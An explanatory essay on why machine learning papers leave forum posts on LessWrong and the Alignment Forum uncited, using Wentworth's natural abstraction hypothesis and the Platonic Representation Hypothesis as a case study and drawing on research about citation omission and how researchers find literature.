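# Why Machine Learning Authors Leave Forum Antecedents of Their Work Uncited

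## What a forum antecedent is, and when a paper owes it a citation

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Much of its theory first appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people post research and arguments without formal peer review. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences and arXiv, a public archive of papers. Sometimes they develop an idea that someone had already posted on one of the two sites and don't cite the post. The omission can deny the post's writer credit and mislead readers about where a claim came from and what objections it has already met. Readers can't tell from the reference list whether the authors had never heard of the post or knew it and preferred to leave it out.

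A forum antecedent is a forum post that stated a paper's central idea, method or result before the paper's authors did. A citation is missing if that post is not in the paper's reference list, whatever the cause.

### The forums

LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone can open an account and post under a real name or a pseudonym, though moderators review newcomers' first contributions. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from contributors with high standing count for more. The resulting score, called karma, helps decide how prominently the site displays a post. No referee reads a post before it goes up, and criticism comes afterwards in the comments beneath it.

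The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and runs on the same software as LessWrong, but only members can post there directly, and the site's administrators decide whom to admit. Most members have some record of alignment research. Their Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply, so the same text often has two URLs and more people can comment on the LessWrong copy. Karma measures how much readers of these sites liked a post, not whether its claims are correct or who stated an idea first.

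### What a citation does

In their letter *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) say that citations give credit, place a claim within existing research, and let others scrutinise it. Citations also support claims that an author asserts without proving, by pointing to the work that proved them.

A citation need not serve all four purposes. A researcher may cite a dataset so that others can check a result, and a rival method only to show how the new one differs. A forum post is usually weakest as support for a claim, because nobody refereed it. Credit and placement do not depend on refereeing in the same way, though some authors think the lack of review excuses leaving the post uncited. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which concerns standards of evidence for safety claims, recalls the sociologist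 Robert Merton's norm of universalism, which ranks method above authority. Applied to citation, the norm implies that where an idea appeared should not settle whether its author deserves credit.

Radu and Rocher write that authors who cite famous figures and overlook original sources credit the wrong person and show a thin grasp of the scholarship. They add that work by amateurs and beginners draws fewer citations than follow-up work by established researchers. A forum writer whose idea a university group later develops is in roughly that position, although Radu and Rocher are discussing scholarship in general and their point applies to forum posts only by analogy.

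### Four relations between a post and a paper

Behind a missing citation there may lie any of four histories, and the authors' duty differs from one to the next.

Authors always owe a post a citation if it shaped their question, method or wording, whether they read it or heard its argument from someone who had. This is true even if the post was rough and they improved on it beyond recognition. A harder case is the author who read the post years ago, forgot it, and later took the idea for a new one. That author still owes the citation, although nobody has been dishonest.

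Sometimes authors know of a post but didn't use it, for example because a colleague sent them the link after they had their results. They don't need to credit the post as inspiration. But if it stated their central idea, they should still discuss it in the related-work section, which describes earlier work and how the paper differs from it. Otherwise readers will assume that the authors know of no earlier work closer to theirs than what they cite. Whether to cite a post that only touches on the same topic is a matter of judgement, as with any other related work.

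In an independent rediscovery, authors reach an idea without having met its earlier statement, directly or through others. They cannot cite what they have not heard of, and if they searched with ordinary care, they have done nothing wrong. The same can be true of authors who miss a refereed paper. They owe a citation once somebody tells them about the earlier post. arXiv allows authors to replace a preprint with a new version, so adding a sentence to acknowledge the post takes little effort.

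The last possibility is that the post resembles the paper only in hindsight. A reader who already knows the paper can see its idea in the old post, but someone who had read only the post could never have stated it. In this case the authors don't need to cite the post.

A match between a forum post and a later paper counts as rediscovery, rather than resemblance, only if the post was specific enough, and a sceptic can demand a very specific post. The sceptic argues that ideas are easy to come up with, and that the scientific work lies in making one precise enough to be proved wrong and then testing it. A loose statement fits many later findings, so a person who posts fifty speculations will anticipate something. A duty to cite every loose anticipation would be endless, and it would reward people for posting speculations to claim credit.

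Credit for evidence belongs to whoever gathered it. But a pointer to an earlier forum post, however informal, still helps readers who want to know whether an idea has been around and what critics said about it. A fair test of whether a post is a forum antecedent is whether a competent person who had read it, but never seen the paper, could state the paper's central claim and name an observation that would count against it.

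### Natural abstractions and Platonic representations

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), published on LessWrong on 6 April 2021, describes a project to test a claim about the world and about minds. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into audio, lists the same text as an Alignment Forum post by johnswentworth, Wentworth's username.

The natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. The first, about the world, is that for most systems, the information that matters at a distance has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Plotting the course of a distant probe, for example, requires a planet's mass, position and velocity but not the arrangement of its rocks. If $X$ is the full state of the system and $Y$ is what lies far away, there is a short summary $f(X)$ such that $P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$. Wentworth identifies these summaries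 with the concepts people ordinarily use. The second part, about learners, is that what *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn to use approximately the same concepts.

Three years later, four MIT researchers argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) that neural networks with different objectives, training data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks learn increasingly accurate models of the reality that casts them.

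| | Natural abstraction hypothesis | Platonic representation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2021, as a forum post | May 2024, as a preprint, then at a conference |
| What converges | Many kinds of cognitive system, humans included | Neural networks, with brains as further evidence |
| On what | Short summaries of the information relevant far away, which match human concepts | Similarity relations between data points, which reflect how often events occur together |
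| Why | The physical world is such that short summaries suffice | More tasks, larger models and a bias toward simple solutions leave fewer ways to succeed |
| Evidence offered | A plan for theorems and for a measuring tool | Comparisons of existing models, and a proof for an idealised world |

Huh and colleagues tested their claim by measuring how much models agree on which inputs are similar. Each model represents an input as a vector, and for each input they computed the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Across 78 vision models and 1,000 images, the models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. To compare vision and language models, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched the vision models' neighbours for the images. The match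 reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that signifies strong alignment with noise or poor alignment.

They also give a derivation. Suppose the world is a series of discrete events, and each kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, relabels every event one to one. A contrastive learner, which trains by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs, does best when the similarity it assigns to two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

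$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity is high when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance would predict. Relabelling does not change probabilities, so the quantity is the same for two pictures, for the two matching sentences and for the underlying events. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only text therefore arrive at the same pattern of similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only if observation loses no information, and real captions do lose information.

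The natural abstraction post has no co-occurrence statistic, no trend with model size and no comparison of existing networks. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. That tool would measure the environment, whereas Huh and colleagues compare models with each other.

The 2021 post and *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) share the thesis that learners of different design end up with much the same internal representations because they learn about the same world. A reader of the post could have predicted that an image model and a language model would come to represent things alike, and could have said that finding capable models with unrelated representations would count against this prediction. By the test above, the post is a forum antecedent of the paper's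 central idea and of nothing else in it. That matters more than it would for an experimental paper, because the conference published this one as a position paper, where the thesis is a large part of the contribution.

The forum literature also developed the idea beyond one loose paragraph. A later LessWrong post, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, formally proves several of Wentworth's results and criticises the programme's progress and methods. One commenter under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* judged the strong form of the hypothesis "pretty much false", because languages, cultures and academic fields arrive at different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. That objection bears on any theory of convergence, and a citation would have led readers to it.

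Huh and colleagues do not cite the post. Authors can replace a preprint, so a claim that a citation is missing applies only to the version checked. The version formatted for the conference proceedings has more than 130 references, none of them to Wentworth, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

In the same list, Huh and colleagues credit other predecessors. They say the idea is not unique to Plato, and they connect it with several arguments from representation learning and with convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth. The closest predecessor they name is the "Anna Karenina scenario" of Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. They define their own hypothesis as that scenario plus the claim that the shared representation reflects reality. Wentworth's post also combines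 those two claims, so that passage was the natural place to cite it.

The paper's citation of Plato also weakens the sceptic's argument. It cites him even though a footnote mentions that some scholars read the cave allegory as rejecting any notion of a true world state. If a loose and disputed precursor can merit a citation, a loose connection is not a sufficient reason to leave out a forum post.

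Of the four relations, use seems unlikely from the text. The two works share little vocabulary, and the paper's ideas can be traced to other sources. Its mathematics follows from the literature on contrastive learning, and its similarity measure from earlier work by Phillip Isola, one of its authors, whose 2015 doctoral thesis dealt with co-occurrence in vision. These sources are enough to explain how the paper came about without any influence from the forums.

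Independent rediscovery of the general thesis is therefore the best fit, but only with moderate confidence, since authors who knew the post and did not use it would have left the same traces. The idea had also spread beyond the forums by 2024. Wentworth had discussed it at length in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, and also summarised it in slides on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation. Someone could have picked up the gist in conversation without seeing the post. If the authors did rediscover the thesis independently, they did nothing wrong in the first version, but they owe an acknowledgement in any version written after somebody points the post out to them.

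Meanwhile, the paper has received the credit. Quanta Magazine (2026) presented the hypothesis to general readers as the four MIT researchers' idea. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) attributes it to Huh and colleagues in its opening paragraph, which is correct for the hypothesis under that name. A student who follows the references back from there will find Plato and Tolstoy but not Wentworth.

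The same literature gives the sceptic some support, because critics have focused on what Huh and colleagues made precise. *Reality and Practice*, a conference paper, accepts the measured convergence and the mathematics of similarity but denies that the Platonic framing follows from them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that methods of the kind used to support the hypothesis cannot distinguish what a representation is about from what it merely correlates with. Without a stated metric, neither paper would have had much to dispute. The 2024 paper became part of the debate because it was precise, and a sentence about the 2021 post would not have made it less precise.

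### Five explanations and the evidence for them

Five explanations could account for missing citations of this kind:

- The authors do not know that the post exists.
- The authors look for earlier work, and their searches do not find the post.
- The authors follow the reviewed-work rule, the belief that they need cite, or compare their work with, only what has passed peer review.
- The authors keep their distance from the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its effort into AI risk.
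- The authors gain by presenting the idea as new, and an earlier post would weaken that claim.

Authors who did not know of a post, or who searched and failed to find it, may have rediscovered its idea independently. The other three explanations usually require that the authors knew of the post, or at least suspected that something like it existed, so whether they knew should be established before anyone argues about motive. A single reference list can settle little. The Platonic paper cites a company blog post, code repositories and many preprints, which shows that its authors did not restrict themselves to refereed work but is not evidence for or against the other four explanations.

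The evidence for why authors leave out forum posts comes in three grades. An author's own statement, in a comment thread, a reply to reviewers or an interview, is the only direct evidence of a reason, though people may misremember or flatter themselves. Reference lists, acknowledgements, dates and successive versions of a preprint show what authors cited and when, but not why, so they don't justify attributing a reason to an author who hasn't given one. Everything else is inference from patterns, such as unusual wording shared by a post and a paper, or a group that cites other blogs freely but never a forum. A survey that showed authors specific posts they had omitted would test all five explanations at once, although few respondents would probably admit that they wanted to look original.

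## How often papers miss earlier work that was formally published

Researchers often leave out refereed papers too. Before asking why a group did not cite a forum post, it helps to know the base rate, meaning how likely the group was to miss an equally relevant journal or conference paper. If authors overlook forum posts no more often than comparable publications, a missing citation needs no explanation specific to the forums.

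Omissions are harder to count than citations because someone other than the authors has to decide what a paper should have cited. In clinical medicine, people already make that decision as part of other work.

### Clinical trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials of the same treatment, so its authors have to list those trials. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, used such lists as an answer key. They collected 227 meta-analyses from 2004 that each combined at least four trials. The lists held 1,523 trials, published between 1963 and 2004. For each trial, Robinson and Goodman found the others on its list that had appeared more than a year earlier, and checked how many of them the report cited:

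$$\text{prior research citation index} = \frac{\text{earlier trials cited}}{\text{earlier trials available to cite}}$$

The median report cited 21% of its predecessors. Counting participants instead of trials gave a median of 24%, so authors were not simply skipping the small trials and citing the large ones. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one.

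The median report cited two earlier trials, regardless of how many were available. If authors were searching and missing some trials at random, they would have cited more when more were available. A constant two looks more like a habit of naming a couple of precedents and stopping there.

Robinson and Goodman could not find out why authors left trials out, and they allow that some authors considered the earlier trials when planning but did not mention them. Published trial protocols, which set out the plan, give this explanation only modest support. *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* found that just 41% of them cited a systematic review or a trial that had informed the design. In *Citation amnesia*, Science News gave two less charitable explanations, that the authors did not know of the earlier work or that they feigned ignorance to look like pioneers. Using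 meta-analyses to decide which trials should have been cited is also a problem because, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, pointed out, meta-analysts include a wide range of studies and trial authors might not consider all of them relevant.

Medicine is an imperfect guide to machine learning. Some differences between the fields suggest that machine learning authors would miss more earlier work, while others suggest the opposite. Two trials of one drug for one disease share the drug's name, so the earlier one is easy to find and its relevance is hard to dispute. Two statements of an idea about neural networks may share no words, and no meta-analyst has listed them. Trial authors also have a stricter duty to consider earlier work. Under CONSORT, the reporting standard for trials, they should place their findings in the context of the "totality of the available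 evidence", and ignoring earlier trials may expose patients to needless risk.

Other differences suggest that machine learning authors can be expected to do better. Many medical journals limit the number of references, whereas the main conferences on language research began to allow extra pages for references in 2008 and later removed the limit. The trials are also old, and practice has improved. Trials from after 2000 cited 2.4 predecessors on average, up from 1.5 before. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* reports that, in a sample of 4,003 trials, the share citing a systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8% since 2020. A reference to a review leads readers to many earlier trials, but an index that counts only citations of individual trials leaves it out.

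A trial may also have dozens of predecessors, each adding some evidence, while a paper built on an idea may have one or two close antecedents. The median of 0.21 measures how much of a long list authors cite, not how often they miss the single work closest to their own.

### Recency in language research

Nobody has compiled answer keys of this kind for most of machine learning, so researchers have used a cruder sign of neglect, the age of the works that papers cite. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) studied natural language processing (NLP). They define citational amnesia as the tendency not to cite enough good, relevant work that is more than a few years old. They say they cannot measure it directly, because only an expert can judge what is good, relevant or enough, so they measure the difference between the year of a paper and the year of each work it cites.

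About 62% of the works that NLP papers cite come from the five years before publication, and about 17% are more than ten years old. The share of citations to work at least ten years old peaked at roughly 30% in 2014 and fell to 17.5% by 2021. Singh and colleagues link the decline to the arrival of deep neural networks in the field. Lack of space cannot explain it, since reference lists grew by about 42% over the same period.

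Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, doubt that the trend toward citing newer work amounts to bias. They compared about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 fields, published between 2013 and 2022. Over that decade, the mean age of cited works fell by 44% in NLP and 30% in machine learning, with similar declines in other AI fields. It hardly changed in the rest of computer science and rose slightly outside computer science. They conclude that knowledge becomes outdated faster in fields that produce it faster. The number of NLP papers on arXiv rose about 32-fold over the decade, so most of the work available to cite was new.

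Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree. They sampled papers from 20 fields and found that the share of citations to work more than ten years old had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, with smaller declines elsewhere. To test whether growth was the cause, they divided each field's mean citation age by the logarithm of its number of papers, and the NLP figure still fell by 10.4%. That test is weak because the divisor rises as a field grows, so the adjusted figure would fall even if authors kept citing work of the same age. Their correlations are better evidence. In computer science, citation age rose with the number of papers between 2000 and 2010 (a correlation of 0.62) but fell as the number kept rising over the next decade (−0.54), so growth does not always make reference lists younger.

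In the most recent of these studies, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined papers from ten leading AI conferences. Authors most often cited work that was two years old. Papers with industry funding cited slightly newer work than papers without, and the typical age of the work they cited declined between 2018 and 2022.

| Study | Papers examined | Mean age of cited works, in years |
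|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 71,568 NLP papers, up to 2021 | 6.0 |
| Nguyen and Eger | arXiv preprints, 2022 | 6.2 for NLP, 7.6 for machine learning |
| Wahle and colleagues | a sample from each field, 1980–2023 | 9.4 for NLP, 9.6 for machine learning |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 conference papers, 2018–2022 | 4.8 with industry funding, 5.0 with no funding |

The averages differ because the studies cover different databases and periods, so the trend within each study is more reliable than a comparison between them.

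These figures measure the age of cited work, not how often authors omit relevant work. A list of mostly recent references may be right for a field that changed its methods in 2014. The figures do show that older forum posts would be at a disadvantage even if they were refereed papers. A LessWrong post from 2010, for example, is now older than most of what AI authors cite. But Wentworth's post on natural abstractions was only three years old when the Platonic representation preprint appeared. That is well within the age range from which authors take most of their references, so the post's age does little to explain why the preprint doesn't cite it.

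### Reward models and evaluation metrics

The closest parallel to the forum case is the gap between research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics. A reward model scores another model's outputs so that training can push that model toward higher scores, while an evaluation metric scores outputs to tell researchers how good a system is. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers in the two areas solve much the same problem, use different names for the same methods and rarely read each other's work. Both areas publish at established conferences, and the same search engines index their papers, so neither a lack of peer review nor distaste for web forums can explain the gap.

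For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers each on metrics and reward models from Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific literature, and collected about 10,000 citations per topic per year. Gehrmann counted a cited work as metric research if its title or abstract contained the word "metric", and as reward research if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations were to the other topic. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own topic, compared with 15 to 20% in metric papers. Gehrmann attributes the lower figure to metric papers also citing work on particular tasks such as summarisation. The pattern was stable across the five years, and smaller samples of 100 and 200 papers gave similar results.

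Reward-model papers also cite newer work than metric papers do. In 2025 the average work they cited was 3.6 years old, compared with 5.0 for metric papers, and 62.2% of their citations went to papers less than two years old, compared with 46.8%. The share of reward-model papers' citations that go to work more than three years old has dropped sharply every year.

Gehrmann cautions that the exact numbers depend on the keywords. A cited paper that discusses "evaluation" but never uses the word "metric" does not count as metric research, so papers on these topics probably cite each other somewhat more than the numbers show. Nobody knows how much they should cite each other. A paper on training reward models has many other works to cite, and 10% of a long reference list could be enough if it included the right ones.

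One example, a translation benchmark, is therefore more telling than the percentages. The benchmark's designers tested whether reward models could pick the better of two translations, found that they did poorly on the hard cases and concluded that the field needed more sophisticated mechanisms. They had not tried any metric from machine translation research. Gehrmann ran one from 2022, CometKiwi, which is far smaller than the language models in the test. On translations from English into Chinese it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the better of the two leading models. It nearly matched the best model on English into German, at 68% against 69%, but did much worse on translations into English. So a competitive tool already existed for half of the language pairs, in published literature that the designers could have searched, and leaving it out changed their conclusion.

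### Why authors miss work that is in the index

The volume of papers is one cause. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations rose about 24-fold, from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Researchers' reading time has not grown to match, so they read what their colleagues, reviewers and recent papers mention, which favours new work from their own circle.

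Differences in vocabulary are another reason authors miss earlier work. A search for "reward model" will not reliably bring up a paper on learned evaluation metrics, and an author who doesn't know the other term has no reason to try it. Software that suggests papers based on a researcher's own history also misses many relevant papers. In *MUSES* (2026), a test of such software, one method received a researcher's record and had to suggest works that the researcher would later cite for the first time. Over 134,314 cases, its top 100 suggestions contained on average 9.45% of those works. Even with 1,000 suggestions, none of the methods tested found as many as a third. The researchers did eventually find these works, but little in their earlier citations pointed to them.

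Omissions also spread by copying. An author who takes the references for a related-work section from three recent papers will leave out whatever all three missed, and so will the next author who copies from that section. Gehrmann writes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, cited none of the earlier research that had used reinforcement learning to train text generators, and that influential later papers did not draw the connection to older evaluation work either. This history is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, since each group could have overlooked the older work on its own. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that language models favour much-cited papers, so authors who ask them for references may add to the problem.

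Some omissions are not faults. Many statistical methods used today go back to a book Ronald Fisher published in 1925, but scientists who use them rarely cite it. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) uses this example to argue that citing every source of every piece of knowledge may be neither possible nor desirable.

### The excess that would need explaining

These causes affect forum posts as well as published papers, so some of the uncited posts would have gone uncited even if they had been formally published. To see how many, one would compare the share of forum antecedents that papers omit, $m_F$, with the share of published antecedents of similar closeness and age that they omit, $m_P$. The difference $m_F - m_P$ is the excess. Suppose, purely for illustration, that papers omit 90% of forum antecedents and that the medical figure of 79% holds for published ones.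 The excess would be 11 percentage points, so about one in eight omissions of posts would need an explanation specific to forums.

Of the five explanations, ignorance, failed searches and the wish to look original can account for missing references to both published papers and forum posts. The first two could also cause more omissions of posts if posts are harder to come across than papers. The reviewed-work rule and distance from the rationalist and effective-altruist communities can hardly explain a missing reference to a refereed paper on evaluation metrics, so they can explain only why posts might be omitted more often than papers. If posts were not omitted more often, these two explanations would have little left to explain on average, though either could still be the true reason in a particular case.

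Collecting examples of missing citations will not show how much more often papers omit forum posts than published work, because people complain when a paper leaves out a post and seldom remark when one cites it. Forum writers also overlook published papers, and people complain about that too. A better method would be to fix the list of antecedents before checking who cited them. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* describes one tool for this, Koffi's omission indicator, which groups papers by similarity and flags any that fails to cite a similar earlier one. If the set included forum posts, the indicator would apply the same rule to both kinds of omission. The result would still depend on how well the similarity measure handled the different vocabulary of the forums.

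In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues cite the Anna Karenina scenario, which Bansal and colleagues described in 2021, but not Wentworth's post from the same year. Age therefore cannot explain the difference. The place of publication might explain it, but so might the wording, since only Bansal and colleagues wrote in the terms that Huh and colleagues use.

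## Authors who have never heard of the post

The simplest explanation for a missing citation is that the authors have never come across the post. The argument for this assumes that researchers hear of most work without searching for it, through colleagues, social media, talks and the reference lists of papers they are already reading, and that these channels seldom bring forum posts to people outside alignment circles. If so, someone can work on an idea for years and publish it without seeing the post that stated it first.

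The argument explains how an outsider could miss a forum post. It doesn't prove that any particular author was unaware of one, and it hardly applies to people who work with forum readers every day.

### How researchers hear of work

The best data on how researchers find what they cite don't support the first premise as it stands. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published papers in 2015 in 15 fields, from biochemistry to linguistics. It asked each researcher how they had found two of the works their paper cited, and how much each work had influenced the paper on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents could name more than one way of finding a work.

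| How the respondent found the work | Share of cited works | Effect on the odds of a higher influence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 64% | × 1.1 |
| Another paper | 25% | × 1.3 |
| Knowing its author | 14% | × 1.8 |
| A colleague | 10% | × 1.6 |
| A presentation | 5% | × 1.7 |

The last column gives the factor by which the odds of a higher rating rise when the respondent names that channel, holding the other channels fixed. It is calculated from the regression coefficients Duede and colleagues report.

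Respondents named databases more often than the other four channels combined, so people in these fields find most of what they cite by searching. But machine learning was not one of the 15 fields, and respondents could not choose social media as a separate answer. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that people have usually seen a machine learning conference's big papers on Twitter by the time it takes place.

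The survey also covers only works that ended up in a reference list. It gives a search run while writing the related-work section the same weight as the conversation that started the project, though the influence ratings suggest that the two differ in importance. Works whose author the respondent knew had much better odds of a high rating, while finding a work in a database barely raised the odds. A safer assumption is that searches supply most references, but personal contacts supply a disproportionate share of the influential ones. An author who hasn't heard about a post from anyone then depends on forum posts turning up in a search.

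Researchers who follow references can still miss a forum post. *Anatomy of Scholarly Information Behavior Patterns*, a 2016 study of faculty in the United States and Qatar, found that researchers generally stop following references when they have enough for their purpose or the content becomes repetitive. If the papers on a topic mostly cite one another, the content becomes repetitive before the reader gets to a forum post. A researcher interviewed for *LitForager* (2025) starts with literature surveys or seminal papers when entering a new field, and a newcomer who does this can easily miss a post that the surveys leave out.

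Software that recommends papers probably adds to the problem. *Scholar Inbox* (2025) describes a daily digest of papers ranked by the reader's interests, and *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) describes a tool that sorts new preprints on the day they appear. Connected Papers builds a map around one paper. According to *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026), it relies on co-citation (later papers cite two works together) and bibliographic coupling (two works share references). A post that no paper has cited has no co-citations, and if it links mainly to other posts, it shares few references with any paper. Both measures would then place it far from the papers closest to it in content.

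Researchers also attend more to work by people they know. *From Who You Know to What You Read* (2022) reports an online trial in which scientists engaged more with recommended papers when a message linked the paper to people in their own network. A pseudonymous post by a stranger has no such link.

### Do posts reach people outside alignment circles?

Nobody appears to have measured how many machine learning authors read the forums. The nearest large study is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which examines how separately researchers work in AI safety and in AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and surveillance. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 that dealt mainly with either field. They then built a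 network of authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it in a network of authors linked by co-authorship, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people of the same category. They used co-authorship rather than citations because they consider it the most direct sign of engagement with another person's research and regard citation data as noisy.

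That choice limits the figure's value as evidence of ignorance, because people read far more authors than they write with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method misses the passive influence that citations would capture, and that it measures social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of intellectual exchange.

Another of their measures suggests less separation. Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

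The more serious problem is that neither group represents forum readers. The safety keywords include jailbreaking, prompt injection and explainability, which attract many people with no connection to LessWrong. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and collected no data on what anyone reads. Their 83.1% therefore does not estimate how often a forum post stays within alignment circles. It does show that AI researchers with overlapping interests can work largely apart, which makes the premise about forum posts more believable.

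Their own reference list contains a small counterexample, a 2022 Alignment Forum post about kinds of misalignment. Two researchers in university departments did come across a post and cite it, but they listed the Alignment Forum as its author instead of the person who wrote it.

Journalism describes the forums more directly, though without measurements. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford argues that safety researchers have built their own system for training, funding and publishing, with LessWrong as a gathering place. Some of her sources say they have no time for conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not submitting papers.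 They say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy. An idea that stays on a forum for these reasons will reach people who learn mainly from papers only if someone else passes it on.

Ford also reports the reverse complaint. Researchers in natural language processing say that trainees in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, don't engage with the main academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Those methods are in published papers, which are easier to find than forum posts. If people inside alignment circles miss those papers, people outside need no special reason to miss a post.

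Several readers of Transformer disputed Ford's account in the comments. One thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because the organisations that bring people into AI safety now recruit well beyond the rationalist and effective-altruist communities. The same reader doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular. Another pointed out that most participants in MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, publish at a main conference. Other readers agreed with Ford, and one defended insularity as a trade-off for moving fast.

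If the critics are right, separation explains omissions better for papers from before about 2023 than for recent ones. People who know the forums can introduce outsiders to posts by citing them in conference papers. If they turn a post into a paper without citing it, outsiders learn the idea but not its source.

People who move between academia and the forums say that some academics working on AI safety regard the forums as an echo chamber nobody else reads. These reports are anecdotal and second-hand, and even if accurate they are ambiguous. A researcher who calls the forums an echo chamber has heard of them. That researcher may well never have seen a particular post, but that would be because they decided not to look, possibly out of distaste for the community, which is a separate explanation.

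The Platonic representation paper is more likely to have left the post uncited out of ignorance, because specialists in representation learning had no professional reason to follow an alignment forum in 2021.

### Debts that authors do not know about

An author who has never heard of a post may still have used its ideas. For example, a doctoral student might read a post and repeat its argument over lunch without mentioning the source. A year later, someone else at the table might build an experiment on the argument. The experimenter could honestly say they don't know the post, but it shaped their research question, so they used its argument rather than rediscovering it independently.

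Duede and colleagues' findings suggest that such routes matter. Authors reported being influenced most by works from people at their own institution, and more so the further the colleague's subject was from their own. One forum reader in a department could pass ideas to many people who would never open the site.

It is hard to say how often authors lose track of a source. Some respondents couldn't remember how they had found a work they cited, and one guessed that a co-author had found it in a database. Respondents tended to rate such works as less influential, with about 30% lower odds of a higher rating, which suggests that people remember where their important ideas came from. But the survey started from respondents' own reference lists, so they had the title of each work in front of them. An idea that someone picked up in conversation and never traced to a text could not have appeared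 in the survey.

Authors may also learn of a post's idea through a paper that cites the post, then cite only that paper. They could find the post in the paper's references, as a careful reader still can, but not everyone reads that closely. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that a substantial fraction of citations are copied from secondary sources by authors who never consulted the original. In its own survey of researchers, which had 94 valid responses, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them.

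If the first paper did not cite the post, later authors cannot trace the idea back to it through that paper's references. Whoever knew the source and passed on the idea without naming it was best placed to prevent the later omission.

An author's statement that they had not heard of a post is good evidence of what they knew. It is weaker evidence that they reached the idea independently, because the idea could have come to them through other people without their noticing. An author who has no contacts among forum readers and has not heard of the post will usually have reached the idea independently, but one who shares an office with a forum reader may not have.

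### Authors who had reason to know

Alignment researchers are the authors least likely to omit a post because they have never heard of it. Ford calls LessWrong a "de facto gathering place" for many of them, and some publish their findings there first. Researchers who read the site every day have probably heard of a widely discussed post on their own topic, though they could have missed an obscure post from ten years earlier, or read it once and forgotten it. They are much less likely to have missed a debate that ran through dozens of posts.

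By Ford's account, applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, so a large part of the field can't have followed the forums when many of its ideas were first discussed. Longer-standing members of the community complain that newcomers to alignment often skip even a basic literature review. These members have an interest in the credit, and their complaints don't establish how common the problem is. But newcomers who start with surveys and a few famous papers, and who then cite mostly recent work as other AI authors do, could easily miss a forum post from 2015.

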